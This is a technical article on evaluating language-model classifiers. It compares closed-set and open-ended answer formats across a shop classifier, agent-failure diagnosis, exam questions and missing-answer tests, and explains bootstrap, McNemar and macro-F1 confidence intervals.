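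| Class | Correct: exact | Correct: checked | Predicted: exact | Predicted: checked | F1: exact | F1: checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 74 | 74 | 94 | 94 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Delivery | 36 | 36 | 52 | 52 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Account | 10 | 13 | 22 | 25 | 0.385 | 0.473 |
| Fraud | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.000 | 0.588 |

Accuracy rises by 0.04, but macro-F1 rises from 0.448 to 0.617 because all eight answers belong to the two smallest classes. The closed-set prompt's macro-F1 was 0.631, so nearly all of the 0.18 gap came from how the free answers were worded. The model now identifies five of the ten Fraud messages without the list, compared with three with it. The overall match rate of 0.94 does not show the effect on small classes, because exact matching accepted every correct answer about Billing and none about Fraud.

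The new macro-F1 is slightly inflated because the 22 wrong answers still don't lower any class's precision, whereas every wrong closed-set answer does. If 7 of the 22 answers meant Billing, 7 Delivery, 5 Account and 3 Fraud, adding them to the predicted counts would lower macro-F1 to 0.57.

The closed-set prompt is still more accurate, at 0.75 compared with 0.64 for the open-ended prompt. Correcting for guessing lowers the closed-set score to 0.667, a lead of about five messages. This suggests that the list helped mostly by letting the model guess and use the shop's wording, and that it did little to improve recognition.

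That conclusion assumes that, with the list, the model either knew the class or guessed evenly among all four. It also assumes that none of the correct open-ended answers were lucky guesses, which is doubtful because "Billing" is easy to guess. Subtracting each format's habit baseline, 0.36 with the list and 0.33 without it, gives 0.61 for the closed-set prompt and 0.46 for the open-ended one. The gap is then 0.15, the same as before anyone read the 30 answers.

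## What open-ended evaluation shows that closed-set scoring hides

Even after a person has read the unusual replies, the shop's model scores 0.75 with the list and 0.64 without it. Advocates of open-ended tests would say the lower score better reflects the model's ability. They claim that a list hides a model's inability to name the class unaided, lets the model rely on the options, forces an error when the true class is missing, and makes different models look alike. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and much of it comes from exams in which every question has its own options.

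### Eight models diagnose failed agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a calendar or a file system. When it fails, someone has to work out what went wrong from its trace, the record of its steps. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave eight models 400 short traces and asked them to identify the type of failure and the step where it began.

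One prompt listed seven labels: wrong tool, wrong argument, missed constraint, misread observation, failure to recover, unsafe side effect, and valid (no failure). The other prompt listed no labels and asked for a description of the failure and a short name for it. An alias table converted these names into labels, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the best-fitting label when no alias matched.

The table shows how often each model agreed with the reference label, and how often it placed the error within one step of the reference:

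| Model | Type, with list | Type, no list | Step, with list | Step, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.885 | 0.613 | 0.942 | 0.909 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.950 | 0.569 | 0.879 | 0.859 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.818 | 0.615 | 0.891 | 0.820 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.927 | 0.564 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.895 | 0.555 | 0.926 | 0.829 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.943 | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
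| Ministral 3 14B | 0.905 | 0.537 | 0.769 | 0.777 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.686 | 0.538 | 0.858 | 0.878 |

Removing the list lowered agreement on the type of failure for every model, by between 14.8 points (gpt-oss-20B) and 40.1 points (Gemma 4). Scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 with the list and from 0.54 to 0.62 without it. Guessing explains little of this drop. Correcting for guessing among seven classes lowers the average score with the list only from 0.876 to 0.855, which is still well above the average of 0.567 without the list.

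Finding the step where a trace went wrong doesn't require a list of failure types, and the average score for finding it fell only from 0.889 to 0.859. The models could apparently still tell roughly where the mistake was, but they agreed with the reference much less often about what to call it. The comparison is weakened by short traces, where a guess will often land within one step of the right one.

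The lower agreement could come from wrong diagnoses or from correct ones worded differently from the labels. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong folder, two labels on the list apply: "wrong argument" describes the cause and "unsafe side effect" describes the consequence. A model given the list can compare the two before choosing. A free answer such as "deleted the wrong folder" fits both, so whether it counts as correct depends on which label it is mapped to.

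Nobody has checked that mapping. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that it assigns 3% to 5% of the free answers to the wrong label. If they are right, it can't explain even the smallest drop, but an audit could find a much higher rate. The reference labels are also unchecked. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the traces and the labels, choosing from a fixed set, so part of the high agreement with the list may only mean that language models interpret these labels alike. The prompt with the list also asked for a root cause and a consequence, each with its own options, so the two prompts differed by more than one list. (The paper describes nine failure categories, but the prompt has seven labels. Seven is probably the number scored, because a model that could never give two of nine labels would have a macro-F1 of at most 0.78, and Haiku's was 0.947.)

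The experiment therefore shows that these models rarely arrive at the reference label without help, but not that they can't diagnose the failure. A person could check the diagnoses by comparing the free descriptions with the traces, without seeing the labels.

### Whether a list makes models look alike

On the traces, the gap between the best and worst models' scores was 26 points with the list and 8 points without it. If the reference label often depends on a convention that the prompt doesn't mention, even a very good model can't score far above the share of traces where the convention doesn't matter, so all the models' scores end up close together.

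Mazaheri and Mazaheri's claim that a list of labels hides differences between models comes from another task, with 684 situations in which the agent should act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. They report that seven of the eight models scored within 7 points of each other with the list, though the range in their table is 9 points. Without the list, the same seven models' scores spanned 14 points. But the prompt without the list still offered six types of action, such as "confirmation request", which correspond one to one to the six labels. It was a closed-set prompt with different names, which probably explains why scores fell by only 1 to 11 points. When the eighth model, gpt-oss-20B, is included, the range is 20 points under both prompts.

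The two formats ranked the models very differently on the traces. GPT-5.4-mini moved from seventh to first in the open-ended format, Gemma 4 fell from second to sixth, and the rank correlation between the formats was −0.07. But with 400 traces, each open-ended score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so chance alone could reorder most of the open-ended ranking.

Harder options can also reveal differences between models that easy distractors can hide. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of several reading questions, the gap between the best and worst of 11 models grew from 0.25 to 0.46. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.035 higher than Gemma 3 12B on ordinary questions but 0.021 lower with pooled options. The ranking of text models stayed mostly the same, with a correlation between the formats of 0.87 to 0.97 on the main tests, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 on tests with images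 and video.

### Right answers without the question

The second claim, that models lean on the options, has its strongest support in exam questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to choose the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions that it had not seen in training, again with only the options visible. The last column applies the correction for guessing:

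| Test | Options | Chance | Options only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, which makes blind guessing harder, but its options reveal more about which answer is right. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and these are probably easy to tell apart from the right ones. In one chemistry question, nine options have the unit J/K and the right answer is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the right answer is much longer than the others.

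Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use such clues when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The trained model's 41% measures how much the options give away.

### Does multiple choice pick out the same questions?

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether a model gets the same questions right in both formats. They used the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, because software can check a free answer there without a human grader. The model was Qwen2.5-7B. They measured agreement with Scott's π, a relative of Cohen's kappa:

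π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

where s is the average share of answers that the two methods mark as right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right with options and 50 without. It gets 42 right both times and 22 wrong both times, so the methods agree on 64. Since s is 0.60, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and π is (0.64 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.25.

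The actual value for multiple choice was close to this invented one:

| Method | Agreement with checked free answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Most probable option, options not shown | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grades the free answer without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the free answer with the reference | 0.97 |
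| DeepSeek V3 compares the free answer with the reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model got the problem right only when it had the options. Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching free answers, but it counted different problems as correct, so its π was only 0.43.

The table makes multiple choice look worse than it should. The last three methods grade the same answers that the software checked, while the first three score the model's new attempt in another format. Even a second free answer would not agree perfectly with the first. The comparison also treats free answers as the standard, so it can show that multiple choice measures something different, but not that free answers are the right thing to measure.

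For subjects where software can't check answers, two people graded four models' free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best language-model matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scoring agreed with the human grader much less. The comparison covers only questions that both graders thought had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without options, so it doesn't show how well matchers grade other questions.

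Some model rankings also changed on these filtered questions. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to answer freely. Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 dropped on MMLU-Pro. Several of these changes were statistically significant. Chandak and colleagues suggest that commercial models do better in free answers because their developers train them for conversation, but they didn't test this explanation.

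### From exam options to a fixed list

Most of the leak disappears when every item has the same list, because a model trained on the shop's class names without the messages could learn only which class is most common. So we can infer little about a classifier with a fixed list from the 41% on MMLU-Pro or the blind scores on Ukrainian legal questions.

Exam options also let a model check its work. If it calculates 2.9 and that isn't an option, it has reason to try again. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, all the models wrote longer replies when they saw options, typically because they first worked out an answer and then reconsidered it if it wasn't listed. A classifier's fixed list of labels provides less of this feedback. If the model comes up with "Payments" and that isn't on the list, this shows that the shop uses another word, but not whether the model read the message correctly.

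A model can rule out classes on a fixed list just as it can rule out weak options on a multiple-choice exam. We don't yet know whether switching to open-ended answers changes the rankings of classifiers as much as it changes rankings on exam questions. The traces in *AgentAtlas* provide a direct test with a fixed list, but there are too few of them to determine the ranking.

### When the right answer is missing

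A closed-set prompt without a "none of these" option gives the model no valid reply to an input that fits no class. Researchers can measure what happens by deleting the right answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with 1,118 mathematics questions and allowed the models to abstain. The right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one cost 1 point. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs:

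| Model | Accuracy, answer present | Picks a wrong option, answer missing | Same, on questions it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The first four models score within 3 points of each other on the ordinary test, but GPT-4.1-mini picks a wrong option three times as often as Gemini when the correct answer is missing from the options. This comparison is good evidence that closed-set scores hide differences between models.

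These figures depend heavily on the prompt, which told the models to abstain if no choice was correct. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, the share of questions Gemini had solved but then answered with a wrong option rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. Some of those choices may have been reasonable under that rule, because answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever a model thinks an option has more than a 20% chance of being right. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made almost no difference.

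Some questions still have a right answer after the reference answer is deleted. Kim and Jung excluded 119 questions because the reference was wrong or another option was also acceptable, such as 15:60 for a ratio of 1 to 4. Including them would have raised Gemini's error rate from 9.9% to 16.0%. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Answers in these subjects are less clear-cut, so both genuine and debatable errors may be more common.

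An older test, in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024), is the closest to the shop's situation. It used 1,000 messages to a bank and a fixed list of 77 kinds of request. GPT-4o was 69.4% accurate with the full list. When "none-of-them" replaced the right class, GPT-4o chose that option for only 1.8% of the messages, and Claude 3 Opus for 0.9%. These low rates probably exaggerate the failure. Many of the 77 classes are similar, such as a pending card payment and a card payment the customer doesn't recognize, and the paper reports no check for whether a second class would also fit the randomly selected messages.

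On simple reading questions with clear answers, GPT-4o recognized a missing answer about 80% of the time when the prompt mentioned the possibility. Four people did so 96% to 97% of the time.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026), a newer test with a fixed list, also found many forced errors. It studied three decision models, which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. The models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices, but for only 7% to 37% of 153 human rights cases where they were asked which of ten articles a state had violated and the right answer was none. Those cases are also hard because the facts usually concern a listed article, and the model has to judge that the state's conduct was lawful.

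The opposite problem occurs when a list contains two right answers. For example, a customer may write that the shop charged twice and the parcel never came. When several choices were correct, Munot's models gave the most favored one a probability that was on average 55 to 74 percentage points higher than the least favored one. Even among five identical copies of one right answer, the highest and lowest probabilities differed by an average of 17 to 79 points. A low probability for Delivery would therefore not mean that the customer's message is unrelated to delivery.

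### The price of "none of these"

Adding "none of these" to the answer options makes models less likely to answer unanswerable questions, but it also leads them to reject right answers. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the answers to some reading questions. Qwen3-8B still answered 97.5% of these questions when only the instructions allowed "none", and 45.7% when "none of these" was one of the options. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 12.0% and 10.3%. With the added option, the 11 models also declined between 9% and 27% of the questions that did have an answer.

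Some models may choose such an option for reasons unrelated to the input. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as a third choice to true-or-false questions, and the accuracy of three models fell by 19.8 points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with random, unrelated words had a similar effect, so doubt about the answer can't be the whole explanation. On multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" changed little. Raman and colleagues found that one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 70B, didn't tend to overuse "none of the above". It was right 85% of the time when it chose that option, and it missed 42% of the cases where that option was correct.

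Whether the option is worth adding depends on how many inputs fit no class. If r is their share, then

accuracy = (1 − r) × (accuracy on inputs that fit a class) + r × (share of the others that the model rejects)

Suppose a shop's classifier is given the option to answer that no class fits. Its accuracy on ordinary messages falls from 0.75 to 0.70, but it now rejects 60% of the messages that fit no class, such as job applications, where before it rejected none. The option then raises overall accuracy if more than about 8% of messages fit no class. If 10% do, accuracy rises from 0.675 to 0.69. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* proposes a combined score that gives equal weight to inputs with and without a right answer. That is equivalent to assuming that half of all inputs fit no class, which is far too high for most classifiers in use.

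An open-ended prompt avoids the forced choice and can reveal which classes are missing. A model that reads a job application might reply "Job application", and if it gives that reply often, the shop knows which class to add. A closed-set prompt with "none of these" would show only that some messages fit none of the classes. The researcher loses this benefit by scoring the replies automatically against the old list, because the mapping will count them as errors or assign them to one of the four classes.

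### Questions that need their options

Many exam questions make sense only with their options, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. A low open-ended score on an unfiltered set of questions would partly reflect this problem. Chandak and colleagues screened MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions for ones that a model could answer without options, and about 5,500 passed. Of 800 that they then examined by hand, 493 were specific enough and had only one right answer. Few law, history and psychology questions survived, so the open-ended version also tests a different mix of subjects.

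Class names have the same problem when they follow a convention. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* discusses a hate-speech dataset in which annotators applied the label "Incitement to Violence" to 150 posts. Jev, which chose from the list and took the name literally, applied it to 85. A model that can't infer the annotators' rule from the class name is even less likely to guess both the rule and the name without a list. An open-ended test would count that failure as a lack of ability, even though the model wasn't told what the codebook's writers had decided.

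A deployed classifier usually has a list of labels. The shop needs to send each message to one of four teams, so it can't use a reply of "Checkout bug" until something assigns the message to a team. Removing the list therefore tests a product that no customer will use. The closed-set format also doesn't always produce higher scores, since some image models score higher without a long list than with one.

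### Choosing the format by the question

Each format is valid for some questions and misleading for others:

| What someone wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How well will a classifier with this list work? | Closed-set, with the same list and mix of inputs as in use |
| Can the model identify a problem that nobody has listed? | Open-ended, with a person checking a sample of the mapped answers |
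| Does the model depend on weak distractors? | Closed-set, with easy and hard distractors for the same items |
| Does it notice when no class fits? | Closed-set with an option to decline, on inputs with and without a right class |
| Which classes does the list lack? | Open-ended on real inputs, with a person reading the replies |

If nearly all messages fit one of its four classes, the shop should judge its classifier by the closed-set score of 0.75. The open-ended score of 0.64 matters if the shop also wants the model to write a weekly summary of new kinds of complaint, which can't be listed in advance. Even then, the score is only a rough guide, because it measures how often replies fit the four existing classes, and a useful summary would name problems outside them.

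For diagnosing failed agents, the choice of answer format depends on who uses the result. A team that counts known failures each week can give the model its list, and the relevant scores are then 0.69 to 0.95, subject to a human check of the labels. An engineer who faces a new kind of failure needs a description that leads to the faulty step. The scores with the list and the scores of 0.54 to 0.62 without it both measure agreement with seven labels, so they don't measure whether a description would help someone fix the agent.

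## Confidence intervals for comparing formats

On 200 messages, the shop's closed-set prompt was 0.15 more accurate than its open-ended prompt. Another 200 messages would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the difference across all messages of the same kind. The method for calculating a 95% interval is designed so that, if the shop took many samples of 200 and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The percentage that actually contain it is called the method's coverage, and with small samples it is often below 95%.

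### Resampling one score

The bootstrap estimates how much a score varies from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the existing one. For the closed-set accuracy of 0.75, the steps are:

1. Draw 200 messages at random from the 200, with replacement. Some messages come up more than once and about 37% don't come up at all. Each drawn message brings along its true class and the model's answer.
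2. Calculate the score on the drawn messages.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Bootstrapping takes seconds because the model doesn't have to answer anything again. For an accuracy of 0.75 on 200 messages, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.81. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same interval, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages such as accuracy. The standard-error formula above doesn't work for macro-F1, which is not an average over messages.

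### Resampling a paired difference

Both formats classified the same messages, and a message that is hard in one format is often hard in the other. The paired bootstrap preserves this correlation by drawing each message together with its answers in both formats. Step 2 calculates both scores from the drawn messages and subtracts one from the other. The 10,000 differences give the interval.

With exact matching, before anyone hand-checks the unusual replies, the two formats compare as follows:

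| | Open-ended right | Open-ended wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set right | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Closed-set wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

For accuracy there is again a formula, which needs only the 40 and 10 messages on which the formats disagree:

standard error = √( [ (40 + 10)/200 − 0.15² ] / 200 ) = 0.034

The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.084 to 0.216. Drawing separate messages for each format would ignore the pairing and give 0.059 to 0.241. The reason is in the relation that Miller recommends for paired scores:

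(paired standard error)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation

The correlation between the two formats' right and wrong answers is 0.47 here. Without pairing, the shop would need about 375 messages per format to get an interval as narrow as the paired one. (If the formats tended to succeed on different messages, the correlation would be negative and the paired interval would be the wider one.)

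### When separate intervals overlap

Papers often print one interval per format and leave readers to check for overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. After the hand check, the shop's open-ended accuracy was 0.64, with an interval of 0.573 to 0.707, which overlaps the closed-set interval of 0.690 to 0.810. Suppose the closed-set prompt had also been right on six of the eight messages re-marked as correct in the hand check. Then the closed-set prompt alone would be right on 34 messages and the open-ended prompt alone on 12. The paired interval for the difference of 0.11 would be 0.045 to 0.175, which excludes zero.

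Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even without pairing. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.92 standard errors, but an unpaired difference is distinguishable from zero at 2.77. Pairing usually lowers that threshold further. Intervals that don't overlap therefore show a difference, but scores whose intervals overlap may also differ.

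### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the messages on which the formats disagree. The shop has 50 disagreements, split 40 to 10. If both formats were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as the shop's, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.00002. The large-sample version of the test gives (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

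McNemar's test doesn't measure how large the difference is. Counts of 40 against 10 would give the same p-value in a set of 20,000 messages, where the difference in accuracy would be only 0.0015. The test also doesn't apply to macro-F1. *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* therefore uses McNemar's test for accuracy and a paired bootstrap for macro-F1.

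That study also uses Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons. With m comparisons, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Without such a correction, a team that tests ten prompts has a good chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

### Macro-F1 and the rarest class

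Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derived a formula for the uncertainty in macro-F1. They used the delta method, which approximates how small changes in the counts change the score. For a single class, their formula reduces to

variance of F1 ≈ F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (true + predicted)

Under the closed-set prompt, the standard errors are 0.028 for Billing, 0.044 for Delivery, 0.073 for Account and 0.143 for Fraud. Fraud has 5% of the messages but contributes 72% of the sum of the four variances. A full calculation also requires knowing which wrong classes the model chose, because each mistake affects two classes. With a plausible set of mistakes, the interval for the closed-set macro-F1 of 0.631 is about 0.54 to 0.72.

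The open-ended macro-F1 of 0.448 has a smaller standard error, about 0.03 instead of 0.046, but this understates its uncertainty. The open-ended prompt got none of the ten Fraud messages right under exact matching, so Fraud's F1 is zero in every resample and adds nothing to the variance. A Wilson interval, which suits proportions based on small counts, allows a true Fraud recall of up to 0.28.

With the same set of mistakes, the paired interval for the 0.18 difference in macro-F1 is about 0.09 to 0.28. This interval has the same flaw, because every resample of the messages used the same faulty mapping and so could not reveal its errors. The hand check later found five correct Fraud answers and reduced the difference to 0.014, well below the lower end of the interval.

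*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) proposes a Bayesian interval that avoids the false certainty for a single class. The researcher adds one to each count of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, draws many sets of probabilities from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution, and calculates F1 for each set. For Fraud in the open-ended format, the 95% interval is 0.00 to 0.38. An F1 of 0.38 would raise the format's macro-F1 by 0.09, half the gap between the formats.

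The delta method needs fairly large samples too. Takahashi and colleagues simulated three classes with 80%, 10% and 10% of the items. Their nominal 95% intervals for macro-F1 contained the true value 79% of the time with 25 items, 91% with 100 and 94% with 500. When the classes were equal in size, coverage was already 94% with 100 items.

### Classes missing from a resample

Resampling can also leave out a rare class entirely. This almost never happens to Fraud, which has ten messages, but a class with three of the 200 messages is missing from (1 − 3/200)²⁰⁰, or 4.9%, of resamples. If a scheme has ten such classes, about 40% of resamples lack at least one of them.

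If the software averages only over the classes that occur in each resample, macro-F1 covers different classes in different resamples. A fixed class list prevents this, but a class with no true items and no predictions in a resample then has an F1 of 0/0. Counting that as zero lowers macro-F1 by as much as 1/k, where k is the number of classes. The other macro-F1 formula that Opitz and Burst describe is undefined in more cases, because it fails whenever any class lacks either true items or predictions.

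*Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) has a severe version of this problem. Its bootstrap draws from 61 genes and averages F1 over 15 classes, some of which have only two genes. A two-gene class is missing from 13% of resamples. The study reports an interval for macro-F1 but none for individual classes, because per-class intervals were judged unreliable.

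Stratified resampling keeps every class present. The shop would draw 100 times from the Billing messages, 60 times from Delivery, 30 times from Account and 10 times from Fraud. The resulting interval describes other test sets with these same class sizes, so it suits a test set built with a fixed number of items per class. Ordinary resampling is a better fit for messages sampled as they arrive, because their class sizes would vary from one sample to the next. The choice matters little for the shop's closed-set accuracy, whose standard error is 0.029 with stratification and 0.031 without.

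Stratification doesn't add information about a tiny class. When a class has three messages, one resample in nine, on average, contains the same message three times. A researcher with many such classes should report their sizes next to the interval.

### Percentile and bias-corrected intervals

The percentile interval assumes that the resampled scores lie evenly around the observed score. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval relaxes this assumption by choosing different percentiles. For example, if 55% of the resampled scores fall below the observed one, the bias correction alone replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 4.4th and 98.6th. The acceleration term adjusts the percentiles further if the score's variance depends on its value. A third option, the "basic" interval, mirrors the percentile interval around the observed score.

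André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the percentile, BCa and basic intervals on 12 medical image-classification tasks with 19 models each. They fitted a distribution to each model's outputs, simulated thousands of test sets from it, and counted how often each interval contained the true score. The percentile interval was the most reliable across settings. BCa had better coverage for F1 in small samples, and the basic interval was usually the worst.

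Confidence intervals for macro-averaged metrics needed more data than those for accuracy. Intervals for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with 50 images, while those for balanced accuracy, the macro-average of recall, needed about three times as many. Most of the severe failures came from unbalanced test sets.

Bowyer and colleagues are more pessimistic about the bootstrap, which in their simulations had poor coverage for accuracy, for paired differences and for F1 in small samples. The ordinary formula also did badly, with 95% intervals for accuracy that contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Their simulated models include many with accuracies near 0 or 1, where both the bootstrap and the formula do worst. If a model gets every question right, both give an interval of zero width. This probably explains why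 André and colleagues found that Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap mattered only below about 25 items.

The simulations also favor the Bayesian interval because they draw the true accuracies from the same distribution it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues report that, with other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the ordinary formula.

All these methods would give similar results for the shop's difference in accuracy. For macro-F1, the researcher can calculate both percentile and BCa intervals from the same resamples. A large discrepancy between them suggests that the rare classes have too few items.

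### Chance baselines within each resample

A baseline that depends on class sizes also varies between samples. Always answering "Billing" scores 0.50, which is 0.25 below the closed-set prompt. Treating the 0.50 as exact gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.31 for the difference. The correct procedure computes both scores on the messages drawn in each resample and subtracts the baseline's from the model's. This widens the interval to 0.17 to 0.33 because it accounts for uncertainty in the share of Billing messages.

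The same step works for the other baselines. For the habit baseline, the researcher multiplies the true and predicted shares within the resample. For an input-blind baseline, the researcher resamples each message together with its blind answer and its answers in both formats. With four classes, a uniform guesser's accuracy is always 0.25, but its macro-F1 must be recalculated in each resample. To compare formats after correcting for guessing, the researcher must calculate both corrected scores from the same resample.

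Sinhal and colleagues apply similar rules in their study of tissue images. They recalculate the random baseline for every set of patches they compare. Where the ranking of patches depends on breaking ties at random, they also break the ties again in each resample so that the interval includes the variation this causes.

### What resampling messages leaves out

The paired interval of 0.084 to 0.216 covers the choice of messages, but it takes the two prompts and the label mapping as given. To cover other sources of variation, the researcher needs additional data and a different way of resampling:

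| Source of variation | Data to collect | What to draw in each resample |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Answers to all messages with each of several examples | Examples and messages |
| Order of the list | Answers to all messages with each of several orders | Orders and messages |
| Distractors | Answers with several sets of distractors per item | Items, with all their sets |
| Repeated runs | Several answers per message | Messages, with all their answers |
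| Label mapping | A hand-checked sample of answers | Hand-checked answers and messages |
| Related messages | The customer who sent each message | Customers, with all their messages |

The resampling is hierarchical for worked examples and list orders. With ten list orders, the researcher draws ten orders with replacement, draws one set of 200 messages, and averages the drawn orders' scores on those messages. If both formats include a worked example, the researcher must use the same drawn example for both.

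If the shop's closed-set accuracy varies across list orders with a standard deviation of 0.04, a test with a single order has an interval of about 0.05 to 0.25 for the difference between the formats, instead of 0.084 to 0.216. Averaging over ten orders would narrow it to about 0.08 to 0.22. The bootstrap can't estimate this variation from one order, and with only three orders it underestimates the variance between them by a third.

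A simpler design is to choose a random order, worked example or set of distractors separately for each message. The ordinary paired bootstrap then accounts for the extra variation, because it becomes part of the variation between messages. But the result applies to the average over those choices rather than to the one prompt that the shop will eventually use.

Mishra and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap to test whether fine-tuning made models follow reassigned definitions. For each of 5,000 resamples, they drew from the ten rearrangements of the definitions and then drew documents within each drawn rearrangement. All ten rearrangements used the same 1,000 documents. If the procedure draws new documents for every rearrangement, as its description suggests, differences between documents partly average out and the interval may be too narrow. Drawing one set of documents per resample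 and using it for every drawn rearrangement would avoid this.

### Repeated runs

A model that samples its words at random may answer the same message differently on another run. If this randomness is independent from message to message, the ordinary bootstrap accounts for it, because the recorded answers already contain that variation. The bootstrap doesn't account for changes that affect a whole run, such as a provider updating the model.

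Repeating the run narrows the interval, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread from 0 to 1, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Treating four answers to each of 200 messages as 800 separate messages would make the interval too narrow.

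Some studies calculate the interval only from differences between runs. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* ran each experiment five times and based its intervals on the five scores. If the shop's closed-set accuracy were 0.745, 0.750, 0.750, 0.750 and 0.755 in five runs, this method would give 0.75 ± 0.004, while the uncertainty from the choice of messages is ± 0.06. *Robustness of AI Models to Synthetic Data in Color Image Classification* states that its standard errors over 20 runs apply only to the fixed data.

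### Errors in the label mapping

Mapping error can be included by also resampling the hand-checked answers, recalculating the match rate and the false-match rate each time, and using them to correct the score. This can widen the interval considerably. In the earlier example, correcting with 100 hand-checked answers changed the measured accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. If the 0.65 came from 200 other messages, its interval is ± 0.07, while the corrected score's is about ± 0.12.

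When a study uses the same messages for both formats, the researcher draws the messages once, scores both sets of answers, and corrects each score with that format's own hand-checked sample.

### Related messages

Several messages from one customer are likely to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than the same number from different customers. A cluster bootstrap draws whole customers instead of single messages. For accuracy, Miller gives an equivalent formula for the paired difference:

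clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( sum over customers of T² )

Here n is the number of messages. Each customer's T is found by subtracting the average difference between the formats from the difference on each of that customer's messages, then adding up the results.

Clustering related questions can make standard errors much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For one model's score, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering by passage and 0.44 without it. MGSM asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered standard errors can still be inadequate when there are few clusters.

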